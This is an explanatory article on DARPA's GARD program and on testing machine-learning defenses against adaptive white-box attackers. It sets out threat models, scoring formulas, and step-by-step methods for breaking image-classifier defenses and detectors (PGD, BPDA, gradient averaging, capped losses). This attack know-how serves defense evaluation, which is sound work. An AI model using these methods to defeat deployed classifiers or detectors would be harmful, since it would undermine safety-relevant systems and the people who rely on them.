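# DARPA's GARD program and the testing of AI defenses against adaptive white-box attackers

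## Deception attacks and what the attacker knows

Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. Between 2019 and 2024, GARD funded defenses for machine-learning systems against inputs crafted to mislead them, and public tools to test those defenses. The work belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit how such systems learn from data.

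Testing was a large part of the difficulty. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide for people who build or review defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that other researchers soon break most published defenses. A defense can score well against an attacker who does not know about it and fail against one who does, so a claim that a defense works means little until the researchers state their assumptions about the attacker.

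### The basic terms

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong or unwanted output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. Attacks of this kind predate modern neural networks; NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates those on spam filters to 2004.

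An evasion attack alters the inputs to a trained model, for instance by putting stickers on a road sign. A poisoning attack alters the training data so that the trained model misbehaves, for instance by planting text on web pages that a developer will later collect.

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The attacker may want to cause any error or one particular error. Someone who writes malware, for example, wants a detector to classify a malicious file as harmless and has no use for the opposite mistake. Limits on what the attacker may change matter just as much, because an attacker without them could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and claim success. Carlini and colleagues add that a defense without a threat model is hardly a scientific claim, because it would be either impossible or trivial to refute by experiment.

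For images, most researchers set the limit as a perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that the threat model allows. If x is the original input, x′ is the altered one and D is a measure of the distance between them, a budget of ε requires D(x, x′) ≤ ε. One common choice of D is ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 4. Another choice is ℓ2, the straight-line distance, which combines the changes over the whole image. Carlini and colleagues concede that neither describes real attackers very well, but they argue for using such budgets anyway because a system that fails under so narrow a limit will almost certainly fail under a realistic one.

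Robust accuracy is the share of inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack. Defenders want to know the share of inputs for which *no* change within the budget causes an error, but for most networks nobody can compute that exactly. Testers instead run an attack and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. The attack may miss an adversarial example that exists, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one, and a weak attack makes any defense look better. Random trials are even worse at finding the failures that an attacker would search for. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

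### Why small changes are enough

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses only arithmetic to explain why a change too small to notice can affect an otherwise accurate classifier.

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the products and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. Suppose the total is 0.8, so the answer is yes. The attacker now subtracts 0.01 from every input with a weight of 0.1 and adds 0.01 to every input with a weight of −0.1. Each change lowers the total by 0.001, so 1,000 of these small changes lower it by 1, to −0.2, and the answer flips.

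In general, the score moves by ε × m × n, where ε is the budget per input, m the average size of a weight and n the number of inputs. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs even though the budget per input stays the same. With 10 inputs, the same attack would shift the score by only 0.01 and achieve nothing, but a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs.

Random noise of the same size does almost no harm. If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.03 instead of 1. Testers can therefore learn little about attacks from good performance on noisy data.

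Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That is a large change, though people can still read the digits. Linearity clearly explains this model's errors, but it is less certain that deep networks, which are not linear, behave linearly enough to fail in the same way. A survey of attacks on camera systems, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), counted the linear account as one of three families of explanation and found no consensus among researchers.

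The attacker in the example needed to know only the signs of 1,000 weights. Kinds of attackers differ in how they might obtain those signs or do without some of them.

### Four attackers

A white-box attacker knows the model's design and weights, while an adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defense in place. A defense is often a separate component added to a classifier, such as a filter that cleans up the image first or a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. An attacker may therefore know every weight of the classifier and still design an attack that doesn't account for the filter.

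Researchers have not always used the term "white-box" consistently. NIST's definition of a white-box attack includes adaptive attacks, but some defense papers have claimed white-box security against an attacker completely unaware of the defense. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined one such defense from a leading computer-vision conference. It used a neural network to remove noise from each image before the classifier saw it, and its developers acknowledged that their white-box attacker was an oblivious one. Athalye and Carlini ran a standard attack, unmodified, through the denoiser and the classifier together. Accuracy fell to 0% within a perturbation budget of 4/255, which was tighter than the original paper's.

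An earlier experiment shows how much the assessment of a single defense depends on what the attacker knows. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting such examples. One, by Grosse and colleagues, retrained a classifier of handwritten digits with an eleventh class for adversarial inputs.

**The oblivious attacker** knows the classifier's weights and ignores the defense. Carlini and Wagner built adversarial examples against the undefended classifier and passed them to the defended one, which flagged 98.5% of them, so a paper that tested only this attack would report near-complete success.

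**The adaptive white-box attacker** knows the model's weights and designs the attack to defeat the defense. Carlini and Wagner ran the same algorithm against the retrained network, including its eleventh class, and it succeeded every time. The average ℓ2 distance between the original and altered images rose from 2.05 to 2.26, so the defense only forced the attacker to distort images about 10% more.

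**The query attacker** is a black-box attacker, who can only send inputs and observe outputs. This is enough to find the sign of every weight in the linear classifier above. The attacker changes one input slightly and sees whether the score rises or falls, which reveals the sign of that input's weight. Finding all the signs takes 1,001 queries. Attacks on real networks often need fewer, and NIST says recent methods typically use under 1,000. A service that returns only a label, with no confidence score, slows the attacker down because each query reveals less. Athalye and Carlini point out that a black-box attacker may well know which defense is running and lack only its exact parameters.

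**The substitute-model attacker** trains their own model, attacks it with full knowledge, and hopes the result also fools the target. Researchers call this a transfer attack. Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed that an image altered to fool one network could also fool another trained on a different part of the data. The linear example helps explain why an imperfect copy can be good enough. If the substitute has the right sign for 950 of the 1,000 weights, then 950 pushes help the attacker and 50 hurt, for a net shift of 0.9, which is still enough to flip a score of 0.8.

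Carlini and Wagner tested the digit detector this way by splitting the training data in half, giving one half to the attacker and training the defended model on the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with an average distortion of 5.3, compared with 5.1 against an undefended pair of models. The attacker needed more than twice as much distortion as it would have with full knowledge, but the defense itself accounted for almost none of the increase.

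Handwritten digits are an easy case, and Carlini and Wagner warn against drawing conclusions from them alone. Results on small color photographs, for which the detector's developers had claimed nothing, do not strengthen the case for it. To catch 70% of the oblivious attacks on these photographs, the detector had to reject 40% of ordinary images.

### Why evaluators assume full knowledge

An attacker who knows everything about a defense can do whatever a less informed attacker can, so a defense that withstands full knowledge also withstands weaker attackers, but not necessarily the reverse. There is also a practical reason for white-box testing. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) attributes its spread to researchers' habit of publishing their defenses and models, which gave others something to attack.

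The main argument, though, is that a defense that depends on hidden weights fails once somebody steals them, the developer publishes them, or an attacker approximates them with a substitute. Cryptographers handle the same problem with a rule named after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who described it in 1883. They assume that the enemy knows how the system works, and they keep only the key secret. Carlini and colleagues apply the rule to machine learning and set two conditions for a legitimate secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

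By this standard, a model's weights make a poor key. Queries leak information about them, and replacing them requires retraining the model. Even retraining may not help much, judging by the split-data experiment, in which attacks on one model worked 98% of the time on another with different weights and different training data.

How much knowledge of a defense a test should grant the attacker is debatable. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) allows a defender to keep some things hidden, but says that in any convincing threat model the attacker must at least know the architecture and training algorithm and be able to send queries. An attacker unaware of the defense does not meet any serious version of this standard. The standard still appears in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey on models that predict how an environment will behave,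 which holds that testing a fixed attack on a fixed defense cannot support a claim of robustness against someone who knows the defense.

The comparison with cryptography is limited because much of modern cryptography rests on formal proofs, while, as NIST notes, the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs of security. Openness lets more people try to break a defense, but their failure is only evidence of its strength, not proof. Bruce Draper, a later manager of GARD, based his comparison on openness rather than proofs. In DARPA (2021), he credited cryptography's progress to letting outsiders try to break things.

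### The objection from practice

White-box testing may be irrelevant if real attackers do not work that way. An attacker normally needs a model's weights to compute the gradient, which shows how to change each input for the greatest effect. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that "real attackers don't compute gradients", and *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites this finding to support the claim in its title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for systems that watch network traffic for intruders. It argues that outsiders have no access to the weights and no sanctioned way to query the system, and that the features of network traffic constrain each other so tightly that many of the computed changes are infeasible. On this view, defending against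 gradient-based attacks takes a lot of resources and adds very little protection.

The best-known evidence of what some criminals do comes from a commercial detector of phishing pages. Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. According to NIST, the attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images. The sample would not include attacks that fooled the detector outright, because the detector would not have marked those as uncertain.

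An attacker without gradients can still optimize. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best, a slower version of gradient-based search. Carlini and colleagues doubt that many people stand to make money from confusing self-driving cars, though a hostile army would have other reasons to do it.

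### What DARPA thought was wrong in 2019

When DARPA announced GARD in February 2019, program manager Hava Siegelmann said in *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (DARPA, 2019) that "we've rushed ahead" with machine learning while giving little attention to its vulnerabilities. DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), described an arms race in which each new defense drew a better attack, and researchers increasingly suspected that defense was harder. Most defenses stopped only the attacks they were designed for. DARPA rated adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs generated during training, more highly, but found that it was slow and protected only against changes measured in the way the trainer had chosen. No comprehensive theory explained why the models were vulnerable. Researchers worked mostly on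 still images and altered the digital file, whereas a real attacker might put a sticker on the object itself. They often assumed that the attacker had unlimited computing power, which DARPA considered unrealistic, and judged the results by simplistic measures with little bearing on security. GARD was to fund theory, defenses against broad classes of attack, and tests built around scenarios, each with its own threat model.

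## How DARPA designed and scored the GARD program

DARPA set three objectives for GARD in its February 2019 solicitation for bids: theory, broad defenses and scenario-based testing. The tests were meant to show which defense works best in a particular situation with the resources available. DARPA refused to fund work aimed only at stopping specific attacks.

DARPA classed GARD as basic research, so the program excluded attacks on military systems and the use of military datasets. But in its March 2019 budget request, DARPA called the techniques essential if the Defense Department was to rely on machine learning in contested environments. A defense that met every GARD target would still have needed separate testing before anyone could trust it in a military system.

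Hava Siegelmann launched GARD, and Bruce Draper, a computer scientist from Colorado State University, took over shortly before the work began. Draper recalled this in 2023 in *How to secure AI systems*, an Open Source Initiative podcast episode.

### Defenders and testers

DARPA planned to fund several defense teams and one evaluation team. Defense teams could work on theory, practical defenses or both. The evaluation team would build a testbed, a software environment for running attacks against defenses under controlled conditions. It would also implement published attacks and the existing defenses that would serve as a baseline. An organization that DARPA chose for defense work could not receive any part of the evaluation contract, so no organization would build the testbed for its own defense.

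Another party, the Government Evaluator, would design the test scenarios and run the tests on the evaluation team's equipment. DARPA filled this role outside the competition. The separation was looser when planning tests, because DARPA invited all the teams to help choose scenarios and promised the defenders ample notice of what they would face.

Draper told Federal News Network midway through the program that 13 teams were taking part, and he later put the number of partners at 15. He told the Open Source Initiative that universities developed most of the algorithms, while organizations such as IBM, MITRE and Two Six Technologies did most of the work on testing. On the program's official web page, *GARD*, DARPA credits those three, the University of Chicago and Google Research with the public testing tools and training materials, but does not name the Government Evaluator.

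One of the defense teams consisted of Intel, the prime contractor, and the Georgia Institute of Technology. Intel described the contract as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort to make object detection more robust through "coherence" in space, time and meaning. The general idea is that an attack may produce an inconsistent scene. For example, if a stop sign in a video turns into a speed-limit sign for a few frames and then back again, a system that compares frames can flag the change as a possible attack.

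Official documents show that DARPA budgeted $6.1 million for GARD in fiscal 2019 and requested $17.2 million for fiscal 2020, when it expected to start building defenses and the testbed. The Pentagon requested $10 million for fiscal 2024 and, because the program was ending, nothing for 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. These figures are plans and requests for individual years, so they do not show the program's total cost.

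### What the defenses had to face

Each test scenario would set its own limits on both the attack and the defense. DARPA's launch announcement (2019) described a typical example, in which researchers had altered a stop sign so that a machine-learning system read it as a 45 mph speed limit, although a person would still have recognized it. In that situation the attacker cannot alter the digital image, and the defender has to respond before the car reaches the junction. In other scenarios the defender might have hours to examine a file.

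DARPA required every defense team to work on still images and on either sound or video. The image datasets had to be about as large as ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, because DARPA considered many earlier datasets too simple. Systems would have to locate objects as well as classify them. At least one scenario in each phase would take place in the physical world.

The plan covered 48 months in three phases, with a main evaluation toward the end of each and less formal ones in between.

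Phase 1 lasted 12 months and used a single sensor, such as one camera or one microphone. Teams working on sound had to classify noises and identify a speaker from a set of 20 people with the same accent and language. They could choose whether to defend against evasion or poisoning attacks.

Phase 2 lasted 18 months and added scenes with multiple cameras or sound sources. The attacks also became harder to defend against. DARPA listed black-box attacks, attackers with more resources, combinations of the best published attacks, and backdoors, in which poisoned training data makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger.

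Phase 3, also 18 months long, combined different kinds of sensors, such as audio and video, and introduced white-box attacks. By this stage, DARPA also wanted "active and adaptive" defenses, which might collect more data when an input looks suspicious or adjust themselves as attacks vary. This goal applied only to the defenses and did not commit the evaluators to using adaptive attacks.

GARD scheduled transfer attacks, which DARPA also called blind attacks, before black-box attacks. DARPA valued transfer attacks as a test because they defeat any defense that only hides the model. The solicitation allowed scenarios with any level of attacker knowledge, so white-box tests could have come earlier, but the schedule required them only in the last 18 months. By 2019, researchers already expected a paper announcing a new defense to test it against a white-box attacker, so GARD's schedule was lenient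 by academic standards. But academic tests rarely combined real objects, several sensors and limits on computing time.

### The two scores

DARPA's main scores combine four measurements of accuracy:

- N is the accuracy of an undefended system that nobody is attacking.
- P is the accuracy of the undefended system under attack.
- B is the accuracy under attack of a system with the baseline defense.
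- M is the accuracy under attack of a system with the new defense.

As a possible baseline, DARPA named the "Madry defense", a well-known form of adversarial training.

An attack costs the undefended system N − P percentage points of accuracy, and the new defense recovers M − P of them. The Defense Figure of Merit, or DFOM, is the share of the loss that the defense recovers:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

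A useless defense scores 0 and one that restores the original accuracy scores 1. The other score, Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense, or DIBD, divides the points that the new defense recovers by the points that the baseline recovers:

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

A DIBD above 1 means that the new defense beats the baseline.

Suppose a hypothetical classifier is right on 90% of ordinary images (N) and 10% of attacked images (P), and adversarial training raises the second figure to 30% (B). A proposed defense adds a filter that cleans each image before classification. Testers reuse the attack that cut the unfiltered classifier's accuracy to 10%, and accuracy with the filter is 70%. The DFOM is (70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.75, and the DIBD is (70 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 3. The filter appears to recover three quarters of the lost accuracy, three times as much as adversarial training.

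The testers then design an attack against the filter and the classifier together, and accuracy falls to 20%. The DFOM is now 10/80 = 0.125 and the DIBD is 10/20 = 0.5. The filter recovers half as much accuracy as adversarial training, so anyone who already uses adversarial training would lose accuracy under attack by switching to the filter.

The low value of P makes the weak test look more demanding than it is. The attack is very effective against the bare classifier, but that doesn't show how well it deals with the filter. The baseline gets a fairer test because a standard white-box attack already accounts for adversarial training, which changes the classifier's weights and adds no separate component that an attacker could overlook. The DIBD of 3 therefore compares a properly attacked baseline with a filter that the testers hardly attacked.

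DARPA warned that a weak attack and a weak defense could be used to game another measure, N − M, the loss that remains once the defense is in place. It gave no such warning for DFOM and DIBD, though a weak attack inflates both.

The formulas also leave out how much accuracy a defense loses on ordinary inputs. N is the accuracy of the undefended system on those inputs, and neither score includes the accuracy of the defended one. Suppose a defense lowers accuracy on ordinary images from 90% to 60% but keeps it at 58% under attack. Its DFOM of 0.6 and DIBD of 2.4 look respectable, although most users would reject a system that makes four times as many mistakes on ordinary images. Draper told the Open Source Initiative that a more robust system gives up a little accuracy, and he wanted testing tools to measure how much. DARPA did plan to record errors by attack detectors as a supplementary measure,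 along with computing time, energy use and the number of queries an attack needed.

### What the targets required

A defense had to exceed a target for each score. The DFOM target rose with each phase but was the same for images, sound and video. From Phase 2 onward, the DIBD target was lower for images than for sound and video.

| | DFOM, all inputs | DIBD, images | DIBD, sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
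| Phase 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Phase 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| Phase 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

For the hypothetical classifier, a DFOM of 0.95 means more than 86% accuracy under attack, compared with 90% without an attack. In Phase 3, DARPA asked for an almost complete solution and also introduced white-box attackers.

The DIBD targets depend heavily on how bad the baseline is. The baseline has a DFOM of its own, (B − P) / (N − P). Dividing the new defense's DFOM by the baseline's cancels the N − P in both and leaves (M − P) / (B − P), which is the DIBD. So

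DIBD = DFOM of the new defense / DFOM of the baseline

In the example, the baseline's DFOM is 20/80 = 0.25. Dividing 0.75 by 0.25 gives 3, and dividing 0.125 by 0.25 gives 0.5, as before.

If a defended system under attack does no better than the undefended system does when it is not attacked, the new defense's DFOM cannot exceed 1, and its DIBD cannot exceed 1 divided by the baseline's DFOM. With a baseline that recovers a quarter of the loss, even a perfect defense has a DIBD of only 4. A DIBD of 100 requires a baseline that recovers at most 1% of the loss, which in the example means raising accuracy from 10% to no more than 10.8%.

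DARPA's targets for sound and video therefore made sense only if existing defenses there were almost useless. DARPA may well have believed this in 2019. It wrote that research on deceiving audio systems was a fraction of the work on images, that nobody had published a physical attack on audio or a defense against one, and that most video tools treated each frame as a still image. But if the baseline for sound had been decent, no defense could have met the Phase 3 target. The image target has a milder form of the same flaw, since it becomes impossible to meet once the baseline recovers a third of the loss.

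A very weak baseline creates the opposite problem. If B is 10.1 in the example, the filter that lets accuracy fall to 20% has a DIBD of 100 but a DFOM of only 0.125. In a test on 1,000 images, the gap between 10% and 10.1% is one image. If the baseline got one more image right, the DIBD would drop to 50. DARPA's requirement that a defense meet both targets offers some protection, because the low DFOM would still rule this defense out.

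DARPA knew that both scores would vary with the sample of inputs, so it asked for histograms as well as single figures. It also required the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of the values from random samples. Since 90% of values lie below the 90th percentile, a defense could pass on a literal reading if only its best tenth of samples reached the target. DARPA may have meant that 90% of samples had to reach it, which is far stricter, but the solicitation is unclear about which it meant.

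DFOM scores from different phases cannot be compared directly. A white-box attack will usually lower the undefended system's accuracy more than a blind attack, and both formulas include P. A rise in DFOM from 0.3 in one phase to 0.7 in the next could reflect a better defense, a different attack or a different scenario. DARPA also left room for judgment, because a defense that exceeded its target might still be impractical if it needed too much computing power.

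### Published attacks and adaptive tests

In the worked example, it matters whether an attack was built for the bare classifier or for the defense. GARD's rules made attacks built for the defense harder to obtain. DARPA stated that the program would use only published attacks to develop and evaluate defenses, and that funded teams were not to develop new attacks to advance their research. The government would define the set of attacks at the start and revise it before each evaluation.

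This reverses the usual order of an adaptive test, in which the attacker studies the finished defense and moves last. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which appeared while GARD was getting under way, describes adaptive tests of thirteen defenses. The researchers read each paper for reasons the defense might still be vulnerable despite its developers' tests, formed hypotheses from them, and then developed their own attacks. They found afterward that some of the defenses could fail in similar ways. An evaluator can therefore reuse part of this work, but someone still has to read about each defense and decide what to try, a step that a fixed list of attacks leaves out.

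DARPA had defensible reasons for using a fixed list of attacks. The program's purpose was defense, and a team free to invent attacks might have spent its money on them instead, as much of the field had. A common list also lets evaluators compare defenses against the same attacks. If each defense gets its own attack, a high score may only mean that its attacker was less skillful or gave up sooner.

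The rule also leaves room for adaptive testing, because evaluators can aim a published algorithm at a new target. Athalye and Carlini's attack on the image denoiser and Carlini and Wagner's on the retrained digit classifier both worked this way, and both would have satisfied a rule against new methods. DARPA's definition of white-box knowledge included the full detail of the machine learning in use, and every team had to deliver its source code, so the information needed for such a test would have existed.

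Some cases are harder to classify. When a standard algorithm fails because the defense blocks or distorts the gradient, the attacker may need to replace part of the system with an approximation or choose a different quantity to maximize. It is unclear whether DARPA would have counted that as adapting a published attack or inventing one. In the solicitation, DARPA told the evaluation team to adapt attacks "as necessary to the Evaluation Scenarios", and gave the physical world and black-box conditions as examples. Both examples are changes of setting that don't involve a flaw in a particular defense.

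Outsiders could supply the attacks that were missing under the rule. GARD's teams published their defenses, anyone could publish an attack on them, and the evaluation team had to add new attacks from the literature as they appeared. DARPA could also renegotiate a team's work if too few published attacks existed. But outside attacks depended on someone the program didn't pay taking an interest in a particular defense, and a team could finish its 48 months before anyone published an attack that broke its defense.

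DARPA's public documents do not explain how the evaluators handled this in practice. The most relevant item in them is a set of sample defenses that Google Research contributed for training. DARPA calls these "test dummies", and each represents a common approach to building a defense. Practicing on them could make people better at evaluation, but it does not show that anyone attacked GARD's own defenses with the same care. A published GARD score would therefore mean little without a description of the attack used to produce it.

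### What DARPA reported about the results

No table of GARD's DFOM or DIBD results appears to be public. DARPA's program page describes the aims and tools but gives no scores, and the budget documents cover plans and spending. The gap is notable because DARPA wrote in 2019 that the most direct measure of success would be continued improvement in robustness over the two baselines. Secrecy is probably not the reason, since Draper described all the program's research as open. The teams may have met their targets, but nobody outside the program can check.

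Officials instead described success in general terms. Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said in March 2024 that the program had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks, DefenseScoop reported. He also said DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office. "State of the art" is a comparison with other defenses, so it could fairly describe a defense with a DIBD of 1.3 and a DFOM of 0.3, which would still leave most of the damage in place. Turek's claim could therefore be true even if every team fell far short of 0.95.

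Draper emphasized tools more than defenses when he described GARD. When Federal News Network asked him what the program would produce, he began with open-source tools for measuring how vulnerable a system is, then said the program would use them to develop and distribute new defenses. In 2023 he told the Open Source Initiative that he hoped to leave behind an international community that would continue the work without DARPA's money. These aims are reasonable, and closer to GARD's third objective than to its second.

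He also doubted that anyone could produce "one defense that will be perfect forever", and pointed out that conventional computer security had never found one. He expected attackers and defenders to keep responding to each other. If developers all used the same toolbox, he argued, someone could build a defense against a new attack and everyone else could download it. This works best when the defense is a filter or another separate component. A defense such as adversarial training requires each developer to retrain the model, which is slow, and the attacker has the advantage until the retraining is finished.

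A general theory would have reduced the need to keep up in this way, because a proof that covers every attack within a budget also covers attacks that nobody has published. Draper had told Federal News Network that he always worried about "the attack we haven't thought of yet", and that GARD therefore funded theory as well as algorithms that could stop known attacks. But in the 2023 interview he said that practice was ahead of theory and that the mathematics still had a long way to go. He wanted something like the relation between key length and security in encryption, which lets an engineer say how much protection a longer key provides, and said that the field had no equivalent. NIST (2026) has since announced a proof, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt, but this result sets a limit on defenses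 and does not measure how much protection one provides.

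## How an adaptive white-box attack is built and checked

GARD's rules confined its evaluators to published attacks, so the value of a GARD score depends on how well they adapted those attacks to each defense. The fullest guide to adapting attacks is *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, by Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues. DARPA partly funded the paper, though it does not specify whether the money came from GARD. By 2020 nearly all new defense papers included some kind of adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defenses they examined, using only techniques already in the literature. They blamed the way developers ran their tests rather than a lack of tools. If they are right, GARD's ban on new attacks may not have weakened its tests.

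### Building the first attack

The evaluator starts with the threat model under which the developers claimed robustness. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, this is usually an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The evaluator also defines a successful attack, usually as one that produces any wrong label, because a model that withstands attackers seeking any error also withstands those seeking a particular one.

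Some claims look doubtful before anyone runs an attack. The developers of one defense for handwritten digits reported over 75% accuracy against an attacker who could change 55 pixels. Changing 25 pixels can make a person read a different digit, so Tramèr and colleagues thought the figure improbable for any defense.

The evaluator then looks for weak points in the paper and the code. The code is usually more useful, because it determines what an attacker faces. The evaluator uses a suspected weakness to choose a loss, which is the number that the attacker will try to raise. The usual starting point is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. If the attacker lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss rises from about 0.1 to 2.3.

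The standard way to raise the loss is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker picks a random starting point within the budget and repeats this step:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α × sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)))

- xᵢ is the image after i steps, and y is the correct label.
- L is the loss.
- ∇L is the gradient of the loss. For every pixel value, it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises.
- sign keeps only the direction of each change, +1 or −1. An ℓ∞ budget limits every pixel value separately, so the attacker gains nothing by moving one less than another.
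- α is the size of each step.
- Proj takes any value that has moved more than ε from the original and puts it back at the edge of the budget.

Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and Proj then keeps it at 108. If the gradient changes sign, the value moves back down. For the linear classifier described earlier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so one step of size ε is enough. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the image changes, so the attacker takes many small steps.

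An attack's settings can decide the result. One defense combined several networks trained to differ in how they ranked the wrong labels. Its developers reported 48.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, after PGD attacks of only 10 steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three random starting points per image. They then switched to an algorithm that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and works back toward the original. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and to 0% after a few repeats. The attack did not exploit the defense's design. The developers had tried several attacks, but most were so similar to PGD that they also stopped too early.

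### Adjusting the attack to the defense

PGD often fails because a component of the defense makes the gradient useless. For example, a filter might round each pixel value to the nearest ten before the classifier receives the image. Raising a value from 101 to 102 then changes nothing, because the filter rounds both to 100. The gradient is therefore zero, and the attack makes no progress.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) avoids the problem by using the real filter to compute the label (the forward pass) and a smooth stand-in to compute the gradient (the backward pass). When a filter's output resembles its input, the stand-in can return the input unchanged. In the rounding example, the attacker then gets the gradient that the classifier would have without the filter. After a few steps in that direction, the pixel value passes 105 and the real filter's output jumps to 110.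 Tramèr and colleagues warn that BPDA works only if the real component is already close to being differentiable.

Randomness needs a different adjustment. A defense called ME-Net discards a random set of pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest, so a step that helps against one set of missing pixels may achieve nothing against the next. The attacker therefore makes the random choices n times, computes a gradient for each draw and follows the average:

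average gradient = (∇L₁ + ∇L₂ + … + ∇Lₙ) / n

Averaging an attack's gradients over a defense's random draws is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. ME-Net's developers had tested their defense using BPDA without this averaging. When Tramèr and colleagues reproduced that attack on one version of the defense, robust accuracy was 35%. Averaging over 40 draws at every step lowered it to 15%.

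The averaging has to happen inside each step of the attack. Another defense, Mixup Inference, blends the input with randomly chosen images before classifying it. Its developers ran several separate attacks, averaged the finished perturbations, and reported about 57% robust accuracy. But averaging failed attacks is unlikely to produce a much better one. When Tramèr and colleagues computed the gradient through the whole blending process, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% the same model achieves without the defense.

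Detectors are harder to attack because the attacker needs both a wrong label and a low suspicion score, and the obvious way to combine the two can fail. In an invented example, a classifier tells cats from dogs, and a detector rejects any image with a suspicion score above 0.5. The attacker starts with a picture of a cat. The margin is the classifier's score for "dog" minus its score for "cat", so the attacker needs a margin above 0 and a suspicion score of at most 0.5. For simplicity, suppose the budget allows only three altered images.

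| Invented image | Margin | Suspicion | Result | Margin − 5 × suspicion | Margin − 20 × suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.9 | Dog, rejected | 1.5 | −12 |
| B | −1 | 0.2 | Cat, accepted | −2 | −5 |
| C | 1 | 0.45 | Dog, accepted | −1.25 | −8 |

Only C defeats the defense. An attacker who maximizes the margin alone chooses A, which the detector rejects. If the attacker subtracts five times the suspicion score from the margin, A still scores highest. At twenty times, B scores highest, but the classifier still labels it a cat. No weight makes the attacker choose C, because C scores higher than A only if the weight is above about 11 and higher than B only if it is below 8. An evaluator who used this loss would report that the defense had withstood an adaptive attack.

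The trouble is that the loss gives credit for more than the attacker needs. A margin of 6 is no more useful than a margin of 1, and a suspicion score of 0.2 is no more useful than 0.45. A better loss counts the margin only up to a small value, say 0.5, and subtracts only the suspicion above the detector's threshold:

L = min(margin, 0.5) − 5 × max(0, suspicion − 0.5)

This gives −1.5 for A, −1 for B and 0.5 for C. Only an image that fools both the classifier and the detector can reach the maximum of 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss inconsistent if an input that maximizes it could still fail as an attack, and they found this flaw in many evaluations. Their attack on one detector used a similar cap. It raised the score of a chosen wrong label only until that label led by a small margin, then optimized only to fool the detector.

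### Signs that the attack has failed

An attack fails either because the defense is good or because the attack is bad. The two are easy to confuse when a defense masks gradients, which means it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

The k-Winners-Take-All defense does this by design. Each layer of the network keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the loss jumps from one level to another, and the gradient describes only the flat stretch between two jumps. Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the 40 used in the original evaluation. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the few adversarial examples they found seemed to turn up by chance. They then averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps. The new attack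 reduced robust accuracy from the reported 13.1% to 0% for the plain version, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for a version with adversarial training.

The second result means that the defense had ruined the adversarial training. Such training works only if the attack that generates the training images is strong, and the masking had probably weakened that attack too. The same thing happened with ME-Net, whose adversarially trained version kept 32% accuracy under the stronger attack, while adversarial training alone keeps more than 40%.

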